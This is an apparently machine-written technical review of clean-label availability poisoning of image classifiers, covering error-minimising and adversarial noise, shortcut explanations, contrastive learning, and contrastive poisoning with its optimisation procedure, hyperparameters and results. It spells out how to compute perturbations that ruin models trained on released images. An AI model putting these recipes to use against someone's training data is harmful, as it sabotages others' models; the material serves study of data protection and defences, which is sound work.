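# Clean-label poisoning of image classifiers with label-free losses: contrastive and multimodal attacks on learned representations

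## Poisoning images without changing labels, and how models learn features

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model fails in a way that whoever altered them intended. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct and only the inputs change. For example, a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" and looks the same, but it contains a faint pattern of pixel changes. An image classifier trained on many such photographs can fit them almost perfectly and still do no better than chance on unaltered photographs.

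Someone might poison images to ruin another person's model, or to publish their own pictures without giving strangers free training data. Most research since 2021 starts from the second purpose, and researchers call data poisoned for it "unlearnable examples". *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual example of a private company that collected more than three billion face images for commercial face recognition without anyone's consent. The computation is the same for both purposes, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a tool for protecting privacy can also serve anti-competitive or malicious ends.

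These attacks are all availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers accuracy on all clean test data. Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify one chosen input. Backdoor poisoning leaves a model accurate except on inputs containing a trigger, such as a small patch, that the attacker planted during training.

The best-known availability poisons of 2021 used class labels to compute the pixel changes. Later ones use a label-free training loss, usually either a contrastive loss, which compares images with one another, or a loss that compares images with text. This section describes the label-based poisons first because the later work reuses their methods.

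### The poisoner and the trainer

The poisoner, who may be a saboteur or the images' owner, perturbs the images once, before release, and has no control after that. The trainer, who trains a model on the perturbed images, makes all the later choices: the network, its starting weights, the training recipe and any attempt to get round the poison. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the poisoner knows none of those choices in advance. Success is measured by the trained model's accuracy on clean test images, and the poisoner wants it to be low.

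Papers on this subject differ on which side they call the attacker. Fowl and colleagues write "poisoner" and "victim". Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, want to protect personal photographs, so they call the poisoner the "defender". Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, also count poisons as defences, and call any method of learning from poisoned data an "attack". Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, use "data publisher" and "data collector". A survey from August 2026, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, uses "protector" and "adversary", and notes that this reverses the classical usage. A reader who sees "a new attack on unlearnable examples" therefore has to check which side built it. From here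 on, "defence" means anything the trainer does to learn useful features despite the poison, whether or not the trainer is in the right.

How much may the poisoner change? Write $x$ for an image and $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the trainer receives $x+\delta$. The usual rule is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon = 8/255,$$

which means that no colour value of any pixel may move by more than eight steps on the 0–255 scale. This is the perturbation budget. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Huang and colleagues take over from earlier research the assumption that people cannot see noise this small. It is a convention, and not a universal one: Yu and colleagues limit the overall Euclidean size of their own noise instead, so two papers' budgets don't always compare directly.

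To find a good perturbation inside the budget, poisoners mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with the network's weights and adjusts the weights. PGD holds the weights still, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x'_t), y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ the label and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change, so every pixel moves by the same amount. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any change that exceeds the budget. For example, if the pixel that began at 120 reaches 129, the projection sets it back to 128. Replacing the minus with a plus raises the loss instead of lowering it. The network $f$ is the surrogate model, the poisoner's own stand-in for a trainer's model that does not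 exist yet.

### Two poisons made with labels

What the poisoner would ideally like to solve is a problem with another problem inside it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ L\big(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

In the right-hand part, the trainer fits the weights $\theta$ of a network $F$ to poisoned images. In the left-hand part, the poisoner chooses perturbations $\delta$ so that the fitted weights do badly on clean data from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, because each update to $\delta$ would require differentiating through the entire training run. The two 2021 methods that later work followed both replace it with a problem that takes less computation, but in opposite directions.

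Huang and colleagues make the loss small. Their error-minimising noise (EMN, or just EM) comes from a double minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big)$$

The intuition is that a network learns from its errors, so if the noise alone brings the loss on an image close to zero, almost no gradient remains for learning from the picture itself. The poisoner alternates between training the surrogate for a few steps on the perturbed images and improving the perturbations against that surrogate for a few PGD steps, until the surrogate's error on the perturbed images drops below a set threshold.

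The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate perturbation for each image, or class-wise, with one perturbation shared by all images of a class. Huang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where random guessing scores 10%. The test accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, fell from 94.77% to 19.93% with sample-wise noise and from 94.95% to 16.42% with class-wise noise. Class-wise noise did more damage on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, reducing accuracy to 3.95%, compared with 14.81% for sample-wise noise. Class-wise noise is also easier to spot because every image of a class carries the same pattern.

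Fowl and colleagues make the loss large. They first train a classifier on clean data, freeze its weights at $\theta^*$, and build ordinary adversarial examples against it, the kind of image that researchers had long used to fool finished models at test time. Then they hand those images, with their original correct labels, to the trainer. The untargeted version of this adversarial poisoning (AP) is

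$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

and the class-targeted version is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big),$$

where $g$ assigns to each class a different, wrong class. Every dog might move towards "cat", for instance, and every cat towards "frog". No alternation is necessary, because the surrogate never changes. The cost is that the poisoner needs a classifier trained on clean data before starting.

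With 250 PGD steps per image and the 8/255 budget, untargeted AP reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is below chance. Targeted AP reduced it to 7.25%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63% with untargeted noise and to 1.45% with targeted noise. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted attacks push most images towards a few wrong classes, so the added features are poor predictors of the label and the network doesn't use them. Targeted attacks force the noise for each class to be distinctive.

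A model that had learned nothing would score about 10%, so a network that scores below that has learned something wrong. The trained network reached 99.99% accuracy on the poisoned images but 6.16% on their clean originals. Where the poisoner had pushed dogs towards "cat", the network learned to associate cat-like features with the label "dog", and so it classified clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this by giving each poisoned image the label that the surrogate predicted for it, which raised test accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. The perturbations therefore contain real, usable features of the wrong class. A trainer can't use this relabelling without the surrogate, and building the surrogate requires the clean data.

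Fowl and colleagues' result conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, who had also tried error-maximising noise and found that its sample-wise form did not stop a network from learning. Huang and colleagues ran 20 PGD steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues ran 250 and also optimised through data augmentation, the random crops and flips that trainers apply to images. The weaker optimisation is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the full one, because Fowl and colleagues report effective poisons over a wide range of settings.

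All these figures come from poisoning the entire training set, and the effect is narrower when only part of the data is poisoned. Fowl and colleagues got 82.30% accuracy by training on only the clean tenth of CIFAR-10, and 85.34% after adding the poisoned nine tenths. With half the data clean, they got 92.48% without the poisoned half and 92.20% with it. The poisoned pictures added little, but they did not much harm what the model learned from the clean ones. The effect is also confined when the poison covers whole classes. Yu and colleagues added error-minimising noise to one of the ten classes and measured 2.4% accuracy on that class and 94.6% on the others. This is enough for an owner who only wants their own pictures to be useless for training, but a saboteur who controls a tenth of somebody's dataset would achieve very little. An owner who wants to stop anyone from building a good face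 recogniser would need most of the world's face pictures to carry the noise, which is one reason Sandoval-Segura and colleagues think the methods are unlikely to see real use.

### Label-based noise as a shortcut

Oddly, driving the loss down and driving it up produce the same outcome. To find what the poisons had in common, Yu and colleagues (2022) studied the perturbations without the images. They gave each perturbation the label of its image and plotted them all in two dimensions, where perturbations of the same class formed tight clusters. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict the label from the perturbation. It reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise and on targeted AP, and 91.5% on untargeted AP, compared with 49.9% on the clean images.

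The noise is linearly separable, or nearly so, meaning that flat boundaries in pixel space divide one class's noise from another's. This makes it a shortcut, an easy pattern that lets a network lower its training loss without learning the features the task needs. For example, the network learns the noise added to dog images instead of the shape of a dog, but clean test images don't contain that noise. The finding also corrects the assumption by Huang and colleagues that sample-wise noise has no explicit correlation with the label, since a linear model can predict the label from the noise.

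A property shared by several working poisons isn't necessarily what makes them work, so Yu and colleagues built noise with only that property. They placed each class at its own corner of a high-dimensional cube, scattered random points around the corners, enlarged each coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels and reduced the amplitude until the noise was invisible. This required no surrogate model or optimisation. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy, between the results for AP and error-minimising noise. The noise took under three seconds to make, compared with roughly an hour for either of the others. Without the patches, ordinary cropping and flipping during training brought accuracy back up.

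Random noise gives a simpler check, because its link to the label can be changed while its strength stays the same. Noise drawn separately for each image is nearly harmless, and Fowl and colleagues measured 90.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with it. Huang and colleagues found that noise drawn once per class and shared by all images in that class stops a network from learning useful features, at least after about fifteen passes through the data.

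Linearly separable noise is enough to poison a dataset, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show that it isn't necessary. Autoregressive poisoning adds noise in which each pixel depends on its neighbours by a fixed rule, a pattern that convolutional networks learn readily. A linear classifier fits this noise at only 39.58%, below the 53.88% it gets on clean images in the same test, but networks trained on the poisoned data still end at chance level. This leaves a looser claim, that the noise must predict the label and be easier for the network in question to learn than the picture is.

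The shortcut in these poisons predicts the label. Most label-based poisons are much less effective when the trainer learns features without using labels.

### Learning features without labels

Contrastive learning is the main way to learn features without labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, the version that most later papers take as their reference. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ unlabelled images and makes two views of each by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring, which gives $2N$ views. An encoder network turns each view into a list of numbers, called its features. A second, small network, the projection head, maps the features to a shorter vector, and the loss is computed on that vector after scaling it to length one. After training, the trainer discards the projection head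 and keeps the encoder.

The loss sets a matching task. Given one view, pick out the other view of the same image from among all the rest. Write $q$ for the vector of the view in hand, $k_+$ for its partner (the positive) and $k_1,\dots,k_K$ for views of other images (the negatives). Then

$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(q\cdot k_i/\tau)}$$

For vectors of length one, the dot product $q\cdot k$ is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced this loss, called InfoNCE. It is the usual cross-entropy loss of classification, with the candidates in place of the classes. Chen and colleagues call their variant NT-Xent, but the literature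 mostly calls that "InfoNCE" too, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes.

Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 and there are three negatives, each with similarity 0.1. The temperature is 0.5, the value that *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) uses for its SimCLR runs.

- The positive contributes $\exp(0.9/0.5)=\exp(1.8)\approx 6.05$.
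- Each negative contributes $\exp(0.1/0.5)=\exp(0.2)\approx 1.22$, so the three together come to about 3.66.
- The fraction is $6.05/(6.05+3.66)\approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62\approx 0.47$.

If all four candidates had been equally similar, the fraction would be a quarter and the loss about 1.39. The loss falls if the positive moves closer or the negatives move away. Its value is hard to interpret by itself because it also depends on the number of negatives and the temperature. SimCLR treats every other view in the batch as a negative, so a batch of 256 images has 510 negatives, and the same similarities would give a loss of about 4.64. With three negatives and a temperature of 0.07, another common choice, the loss would be about 0.00003.

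A network can solve the matching task without learning what a dog looks like. Chen and colleagues point out that two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, so a colour histogram can be enough to match them. With only one kind of distortion, their networks could identify the positive pairs almost perfectly and still had poor features. Increasing the colour distortion from an eighth of the standard strength to full strength blocked this shortcut and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the same change lowered the accuracy of ordinary supervised training from 77.0% to 75.7%. Contrastive training therefore has its own shortcuts, which help a network match crops rather than predict labels. A poisoner who wants to plant one has to make it survive much stronger augmentations than those used in supervised training.

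SimCLR needs large batches, because the negatives come from the batch. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, avoid this with MoCo, which keeps a long queue of vectors from earlier batches and draws its negatives from there. Vectors in a queue go stale if the encoder that made them changes quickly. MoCo therefore has two encoders. Training updates the first in the ordinary way. The second, the momentum encoder, trails behind it as a running average:

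$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k+(1-m)\,\theta_q$$

At the default $m=0.999$, each step moves the momentum encoder's weights $\theta_k$ a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder's weights $\theta_q$. No gradient passes through the momentum encoder.

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduces BYOL, which keeps the momentum encoder but drops the negatives. The main network takes one view of an image and passes its vector through a small additional network, the predictor, which predicts the momentum encoder's vector for the other view. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target, both scaled to length one, which equals $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Giving every image the same vector would make the loss zero and the vectors useless. Grill and colleagues report that training did not end up there, and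 they credit the combination of the predictor and the slowly changing momentum encoder. Some experiments support this hypothesis, but it is not proven. The poisoning literature counts BYOL among the contrastive algorithms, even though it has no negatives to contrast against.

None of these methods produces a classifier, so researchers test the features by freezing the encoder and training a single linear layer on top of it with labelled images. With this test, called a linear probe, BYOL reached 74.3% on ImageNet using a ResNet-50, and SimCLR reached 76.5% using a larger network. Researchers also use the probe to measure how much poisoning damages contrastive training, but they differ on which images to train it on. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, train it on clean labelled images, while Wang and colleagues train it on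 the poisoned ones. A probe trained on clean images measures only whether the encoder's features are still useful. If the probe is trained on poisoned images, a low score can come from a damaged encoder, a linear layer corrupted by the poison, or both.

The probe needs labels. Two further measures describe the features without any, and both come from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Feature vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. Alignment is how close together the two views of one image lie on it:

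$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|_2^{2}$$

Uniformity is how evenly the features of all images spread over it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\ \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\ e^{-2\|f(x)-f(z)\|_2^2}$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one image, and $x$ and $z$ are independent draws from the data. The general definitions don't fix the exponents at 2, but Wang and colleagues use that value on poisons. Lower is better for both losses. In the small case above, a positive with similarity 0.9 has squared distance $2-2\times0.9=0.2$, so the alignment loss is 0.2. If all pairs of different images had similarity 0.1, their squared distance would be 1.8 and the uniformity loss would be −3.6. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would have a perfect alignment loss of 0 and the worst possible uniformity loss, also 0.

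Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives grows, the InfoNCE loss (less a constant) splits into two terms. Perfect alignment minimises one, and perfect uniformity minimises the other wherever it is attainable. No encoder can achieve both exactly on a finite set of images, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to a single point and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. Researchers studying poisons can use the split to identify which term a perturbation has made easy to minimise.

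### Matching images with captions

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, applies the same idea across two kinds of data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it, with a training set of 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. The two views of SimCLR become an image and its caption. An image encoder produces a vector $u_i$ for image $i$, a text encoder produces a vector $v_i$ of the same length for its caption, and the other captions in the batch are the negatives:

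$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_j\cdot v_i/\tau)}\right)$$

The first logarithm is InfoNCE for matching an image to its caption among $N$ captions, and the second is InfoNCE for matching a caption to its image. If an image has similarity 0.9 to its own caption and 0.1 to three others, the image-to-caption half of the loss is again 0.47 at temperature 0.5.

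CLIP's training produces one vector space that holds both images and text. A trained CLIP model can classify images with no further training. One writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose vector is nearest to the image's. CLIP trains without class labels, but captions often name what is in the picture, so its training is less label-free than SimCLR's. The training sets come from the open web and are so large that nobody checks them by hand. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) describes one of them, LAION-2B, which contains two billion image-text pairs filtered by OpenAI's CLIP models. A poisoner can target CLIP by tampering with its image-caption training data, or use a trained CLIP model as a surrogate for computing noise to add to ordinary pictures.

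### Three meanings of "label-free"

Papers on these attacks use "label-free", "unsupervised" and "label-agnostic" loosely, and the words can describe three separate facts.

A poisoner can use a loss that needs no labels. He, Zha and Katabi compute their noise by minimising a contrastive loss instead of the classification loss used for error-minimising noise. The class-wise form of their attack still requires the poisoner to know the classes, because all images of a class share one perturbation. Wang and colleagues write that contrastive poisoning requires no label information, but this is true only of the sample-wise form.

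The poisoner may not know which labels the trainer will use. For example, someone who poisons their holiday pictures before posting them cannot tell whether a stranger will sort them by person, place or breed of dog. A poison made without knowing the trainer's labels is label-agnostic. Its loss can still use labels, because the poisoner could invent categories, or take them from a CLIP model, and apply an ordinary classification loss to those.

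The trainer may also learn features without labels, as SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL do, and use labels only afterwards to train a linear probe. This doesn't determine whether the poison was made with labels. For example, adversarial poisoning, which uses labels, can be tested against SimCLR, and sample-wise contrastive poisoning, which doesn't, can be tested against an ordinary classifier trained with labels.

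## 2022: Poisoning the contrastive loss directly

A trainer can avoid most of the damage from label-based poison by learning features without the labels. He, Zha and Katabi trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 images with sample-wise error-minimising noise, and a linear probe on the features reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% after training on clean images. Adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy further, to 81.5%. Both poisons push an ordinary supervised classifier down to about 20% or lower. MoCo and BYOL held up about as well as SimCLR, with 90.9% and 91.6% on error-minimising noise and 80.3% and 78.6% on adversarial poisoning. Error-minimising noise did slightly less harm to SimCLR than random noise of the same strength, which brought accuracy to 90.4%.

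Later measurements mostly agree. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports 89.5% accuracy for SimCLR on error-minimising noise, against 91.7% on clean images. Wang and colleagues found that ten label-based poisons left SimCLR at 86.1% to 90.6%. Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested seven in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026), and six left it at 75.8% to 88.9%. The seventh, CUDA, left it at 66.6%. CUDA blurs every image of a class with the same random filter instead of adding noise. Results for adversarial poisoning vary more. Wang and colleagues measured 48.4% for the targeted form and 41.5% for the untargeted form, but they trained the linear probe on poisoned images.

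He and colleagues attribute the noise's failure to the labels, because the noise forms one cluster per class and contrastive training doesn't use classes. Huang, Styborski and colleagues attribute it to the augmentations. Contrastive training favours features that stay the same when an image is cropped or recoloured, so an encoder ignores any pattern that cropping and recolouring distort. CUDA fits this explanation because its blur survives both. A poisoner could address the first possible cause by computing the noise without labels, and the second by computing noise that survives the augmentations. He and colleagues' attack allows both.

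### Lowering the contrastive loss with noise

Contrastive Poisoning (CP), which the first version of the paper calls EMP-CL, keeps the double minimisation behind error-minimising noise and replaces the loss:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{\{x_i\}_{i=1}^{B}}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f;\{x_i+\delta_i\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $B$ is the number of images in a batch, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ is the loss of the contrastive algorithm the poisoner has chosen, which is InfoNCE for SimCLR and MoCo and the squared distance for BYOL. The objective contains no label $y$. In classification, each image has its own loss, but InfoNCE compares an image with the others in its batch, so the noise that works for one image depends on which others are in the batch. The poisoner therefore has to update the noise of many images together, over many random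 batches.

The procedure alternates between the encoder and the noise:

1. With the noise fixed, the poisoner trains the encoder on $T_\theta$ batches. Each image gets its current noise and then two random augmentations, and the weights take an ordinary gradient step.
2. With the encoder fixed, the poisoner draws $T_\delta$ more batches and applies $T_p$ steps of PGD to each. Every step moves the noise in the direction that lowers the contrastive loss and clips it to the budget.
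3. After $T$ rounds of this, the poisoner discards the encoder and releases the images.

Like error-minimising noise, CP has a sample-wise form, which needs no labels at any point, and a class-wise form, which does need them.

For sample-wise noise, He and colleagues set $T=600$, $T_\theta=T_\delta=100$ and $T_p=5$. With batches of 512 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each image's noise gets roughly 3,000 PGD steps, compared with the 250 Fowl and colleagues used for adversarial poisoning. Each step moves a pixel by at most a tenth of the perturbation budget.

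Class-wise noise has far fewer values to learn and uses $T=200$, $T_\theta=T_\delta=20$ and $T_p=1$. About 51 images in a batch share each pattern, so a single step already draws on many images. The poisoner switches between updating the encoder and the noise more often here, so that the patterns work throughout training instead of fitting the encoder at only one moment.

### Gradients through the augmentations and both encoders

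On their poster, He and colleagues say that backpropagating through both the data augmentations and the momentum encoder is key to the method.

The noise sits in the original image, but the contrastive loss applies to augmented views of it. To move a pixel in a useful direction, the poisoner must know how each view changes with that pixel. This is possible because the usual augmentations are differentiable. For cropping, flipping and resizing, every output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels:

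$$O_{c,p,q}=\sum_{h,w}\alpha_{h,w}\,I_{c,h,w}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{\partial O_{c,p,q}}{\partial I_{c,h,w}}=\alpha_{h,w}$$

$I$ is the input image, $O$ is the view, $c$ is the colour channel, and the remaining indices are positions. A crop or flip only moves pixels, so the weight is 1 for the pixel that ends up at a given position and 0 for all others. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and the weights are the blending proportions.

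Colour changes work in the same way. A greyscale view replaces all three channels with $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$, so raising a pixel's blue value by the full eight steps changes the view by only 0.9 of a step, while the same change in green changes it by 4.7. With the gradient running through the greyscale operation, the poisoner can search for changes that lower the loss after augmentation, not just before it. He et al. wrote their own differentiable augmentations because an existing library, Kornia, processed images differently from the software that trainers commonly use.

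The momentum encoder matters for MoCo and BYOL. Write $q$ for the vector that the main encoder produces from one view and $k_+$ for the vector that the momentum encoder produces from the other. Both views contain the noise $\delta$, so the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q}\frac{\partial q}{\partial \delta}+\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial k_+}\frac{\partial k_+}{\partial \delta}$$

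Standard training code blocks gradients through the momentum encoder because its weights follow a running average instead. A poisoner who reuses that code gets only the gradient through the query encoder, which treats the positive key $k_+$ as fixed even though it changes with the noise. Hao He and colleagues backpropagate through both encoders and call this the dual-branch scheme. The extra gradient updates only the noise, and the momentum encoder's weights still follow the running average.

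Adding the second term made the poison much more effective. When poisoner and trainer both used MoCo, sample-wise noise computed from the first term alone reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 74.8%, while noise computed from both terms reduced it to 55.1%. For BYOL the figures were 79.9% and 59.6%. The second term lowered accuracy by a further 6.5 to 20.3 points in all twelve combinations of attack and trainer that He and colleagues compared, including some where the trainer used SimCLR, which has no momentum encoder.

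### Damage to the features

He and colleagues also built an adversarial counterpart to CP. The poisoner trains an encoder on clean images, freezes it, and then looks for noise that raises the encoder's contrastive loss. The table gives linear-probe accuracies in per cent when the poison covers every training image and the poisoner correctly guesses the trainer's algorithm. ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images.

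| Dataset | Trainer's algorithm | Clean | Adversarial version | Sample-wise CP | Class-wise CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.8 | 80.2 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 91.8 | 82.7 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 92.2 | 84.2 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 63.6 | 46.9 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo v2 | 65.2 | 46.7 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 65.3 | 51.5 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
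| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 69.3 | 59.1 | 48.2 | 55.6 |

CP lowers the accuracy of contrastive learning, but by less than label-based poisons lower the accuracy of supervised training. The strongest label-based poisons reduce a classifier to chance accuracy or below, whereas the strongest CP attack leaves SimCLR at 44.9% on a task where chance is 10%. On ImageNet-100, the poisoned encoder keeps more than two thirds of its clean accuracy.

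Raising the contrastive loss works much less well as an attack than lowering it, the reverse of what Fowl and colleagues found in supervised learning. This is probably because contrastive training has no labels. Adversarial poisoning works on a classifier by pairing the features of one class with the label of another, which can't happen without labels. The encoder can learn to ignore noise that only makes two views harder to match.

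The poisoning also lowers accuracy on datasets the poisoner never altered. He and colleagues trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10, froze the encoder, and fitted linear layers to other, clean datasets. Sample-wise CP lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 16.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.2% to 43.1% on STL-10, a set of larger pictures in ten classes. With an encoder trained on poisoned ImageNet-100, accuracy fell less, from 72.5% to 59.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.0% to 67.8% on STL-10. The damage must come from the encoder, since the linear layers were trained only on clean images.

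The attack also works when the trainer uses a different network from the one used to compute the noise. Sample-wise noise computed with a ResNet-18 reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 35.1% with a VGG-19, 42.6% with a MobileNetV2, 48.4% with a DenseNet-121 and 49.1% with a ResNet-50. With clean images, those networks reached between 88.3% and 93.5%. The experiment covered only convolutional networks, not transformers.

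A different algorithm is a better escape. The next table shows what happens on CIFAR-10 when the poisoner and the trainer use different ones.

| Poison | Trainer uses SimCLR | Trainer uses MoCo v2 | Trainer uses BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise, made with SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Sample-wise, made with MoCo v2 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| Sample-wise, made with BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
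| Class-wise, made with SimCLR | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Class-wise, made with MoCo v2 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Class-wise, made with BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

Sample-wise noise made with SimCLR is the most damaging poison in the table, reducing SimCLR's accuracy to 44.9%, but it is also the easiest to evade, since a trainer who switches to BYOL gets 85.4%. Class-wise noise does about the same harm to all three algorithms. He and colleagues noticed that the class-wise patterns resemble chessboards whichever algorithm produced them, and suggest that this similarity may be why they transfer.

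A poisoner who cannot predict the trainer's choice can compare the highest accuracy in each row. By that standard, class-wise noise made with BYOL is best, since no trainer in the table gets above 61.8%. Sample-wise noise made with BYOL keeps every trainer at or below 65.1% and requires no labels. The difference is about three points, less than the contrast He and colleagues draw between the two forms would suggest.

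### Matching two views without the object

The poster by He and colleagues describes the noise as a shortcut for minimising the contrastive loss without learning real features. The small InfoNCE example shows how that can happen. With similarities of 0.9 for the positive and 0.1 for each of the three negatives, the loss was 0.47. Suppose each image now carries noise that the encoder can recognise in both of its views and that differs from the noise on other images. The positive rises to 1.0 and the negatives fall to −0.3:

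- The positive contributes $\exp(1.0/0.5)=\exp(2)\approx 7.39$.
- Each negative contributes $\exp(-0.3/0.5)=\exp(-0.6)\approx 0.55$, so the three together come to about 1.65.
- The fraction is $7.39/(7.39+1.65)\approx 0.82$, and the loss is $-\log 0.82\approx 0.20$.

The loss has more than halved, the alignment loss has fallen from 0.2 to 0, and the uniformity loss has fallen from −3.6 to −5.2, so this encoder looks better on all three measures than the one trained on clean pictures. But all three were measured on images that contain the noise. If the noise is removed and the encoder, with no pattern to go by, gives all four candidates the same similarity, the loss is 1.39, no better than guessing. An encoder that had learned to recognise dogs and one that had learned to recognise noise could both score 0.20 on the poisoned images, so a trainer watching the loss cannot tell which one training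 has produced.

Measurements on real encoders are consistent with this explanation. He et al. tracked SimCLR's losses during training and found that CP pushed both the InfoNCE loss and the alignment loss well below their values on clean data. The two views of a poisoned image had almost the same feature vector. The effect was larger for sample-wise noise than for class-wise noise, and sample-wise noise also damaged SimCLR more.

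Wang and colleagues compared how a poisoned SimCLR encoder treats clean and poisoned images. With CP, the encoder's alignment loss was 0.55 higher on clean images than on poisoned ones, a difference of about 0.28 in cosine similarity. With error-minimising noise, the gap was 0.05. The gap in uniformity loss was 0.87 for CP and 0.03 for error-minimising noise. He and colleagues describe CP mainly as a shortcut to alignment, but the uniformity figure suggests that the noise also helps with the other half of the contrastive objective, telling images apart, since clean images bunch together without it.

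The contrastive loss is inherently easy to satisfy, as Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* They treat an image as the product of several independent features, such as colour, shape and texture. With unlimited negatives, and with each feature spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that for any one feature there is an encoder that ignores it completely and another that captures it, and that both reach the lowest possible loss. This happens because one evenly spread feature is enough to give every image its own place. Once an encoder has learned such a feature, learning the others cannot lower the loss further.

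Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders, with various settings, on unpoisoned artificial images that differed in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss made fewer errors on colour and more on shape and texture. In contrastive poisoning (CP), noise takes the place of colour, but an attacker designs it to be easy for the encoder to use.

Two of CP's inventors, He and Katabi, had come across this before. Their 2020 paper with Li, Fan and colleagues, *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, explains why training doesn't escape such a solution by itself. Suppose an encoder's output has so few dimensions that it has to drop information, and that it is the best possible encoder of that size. Adding more dimensions and setting them all to zero leaves the dot products unchanged, so the loss stays the same. Li and colleagues prove that,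 under mild conditions, the enlarged encoder sits at a local minimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero. The best achievable loss also hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so there is little to gain by escaping.

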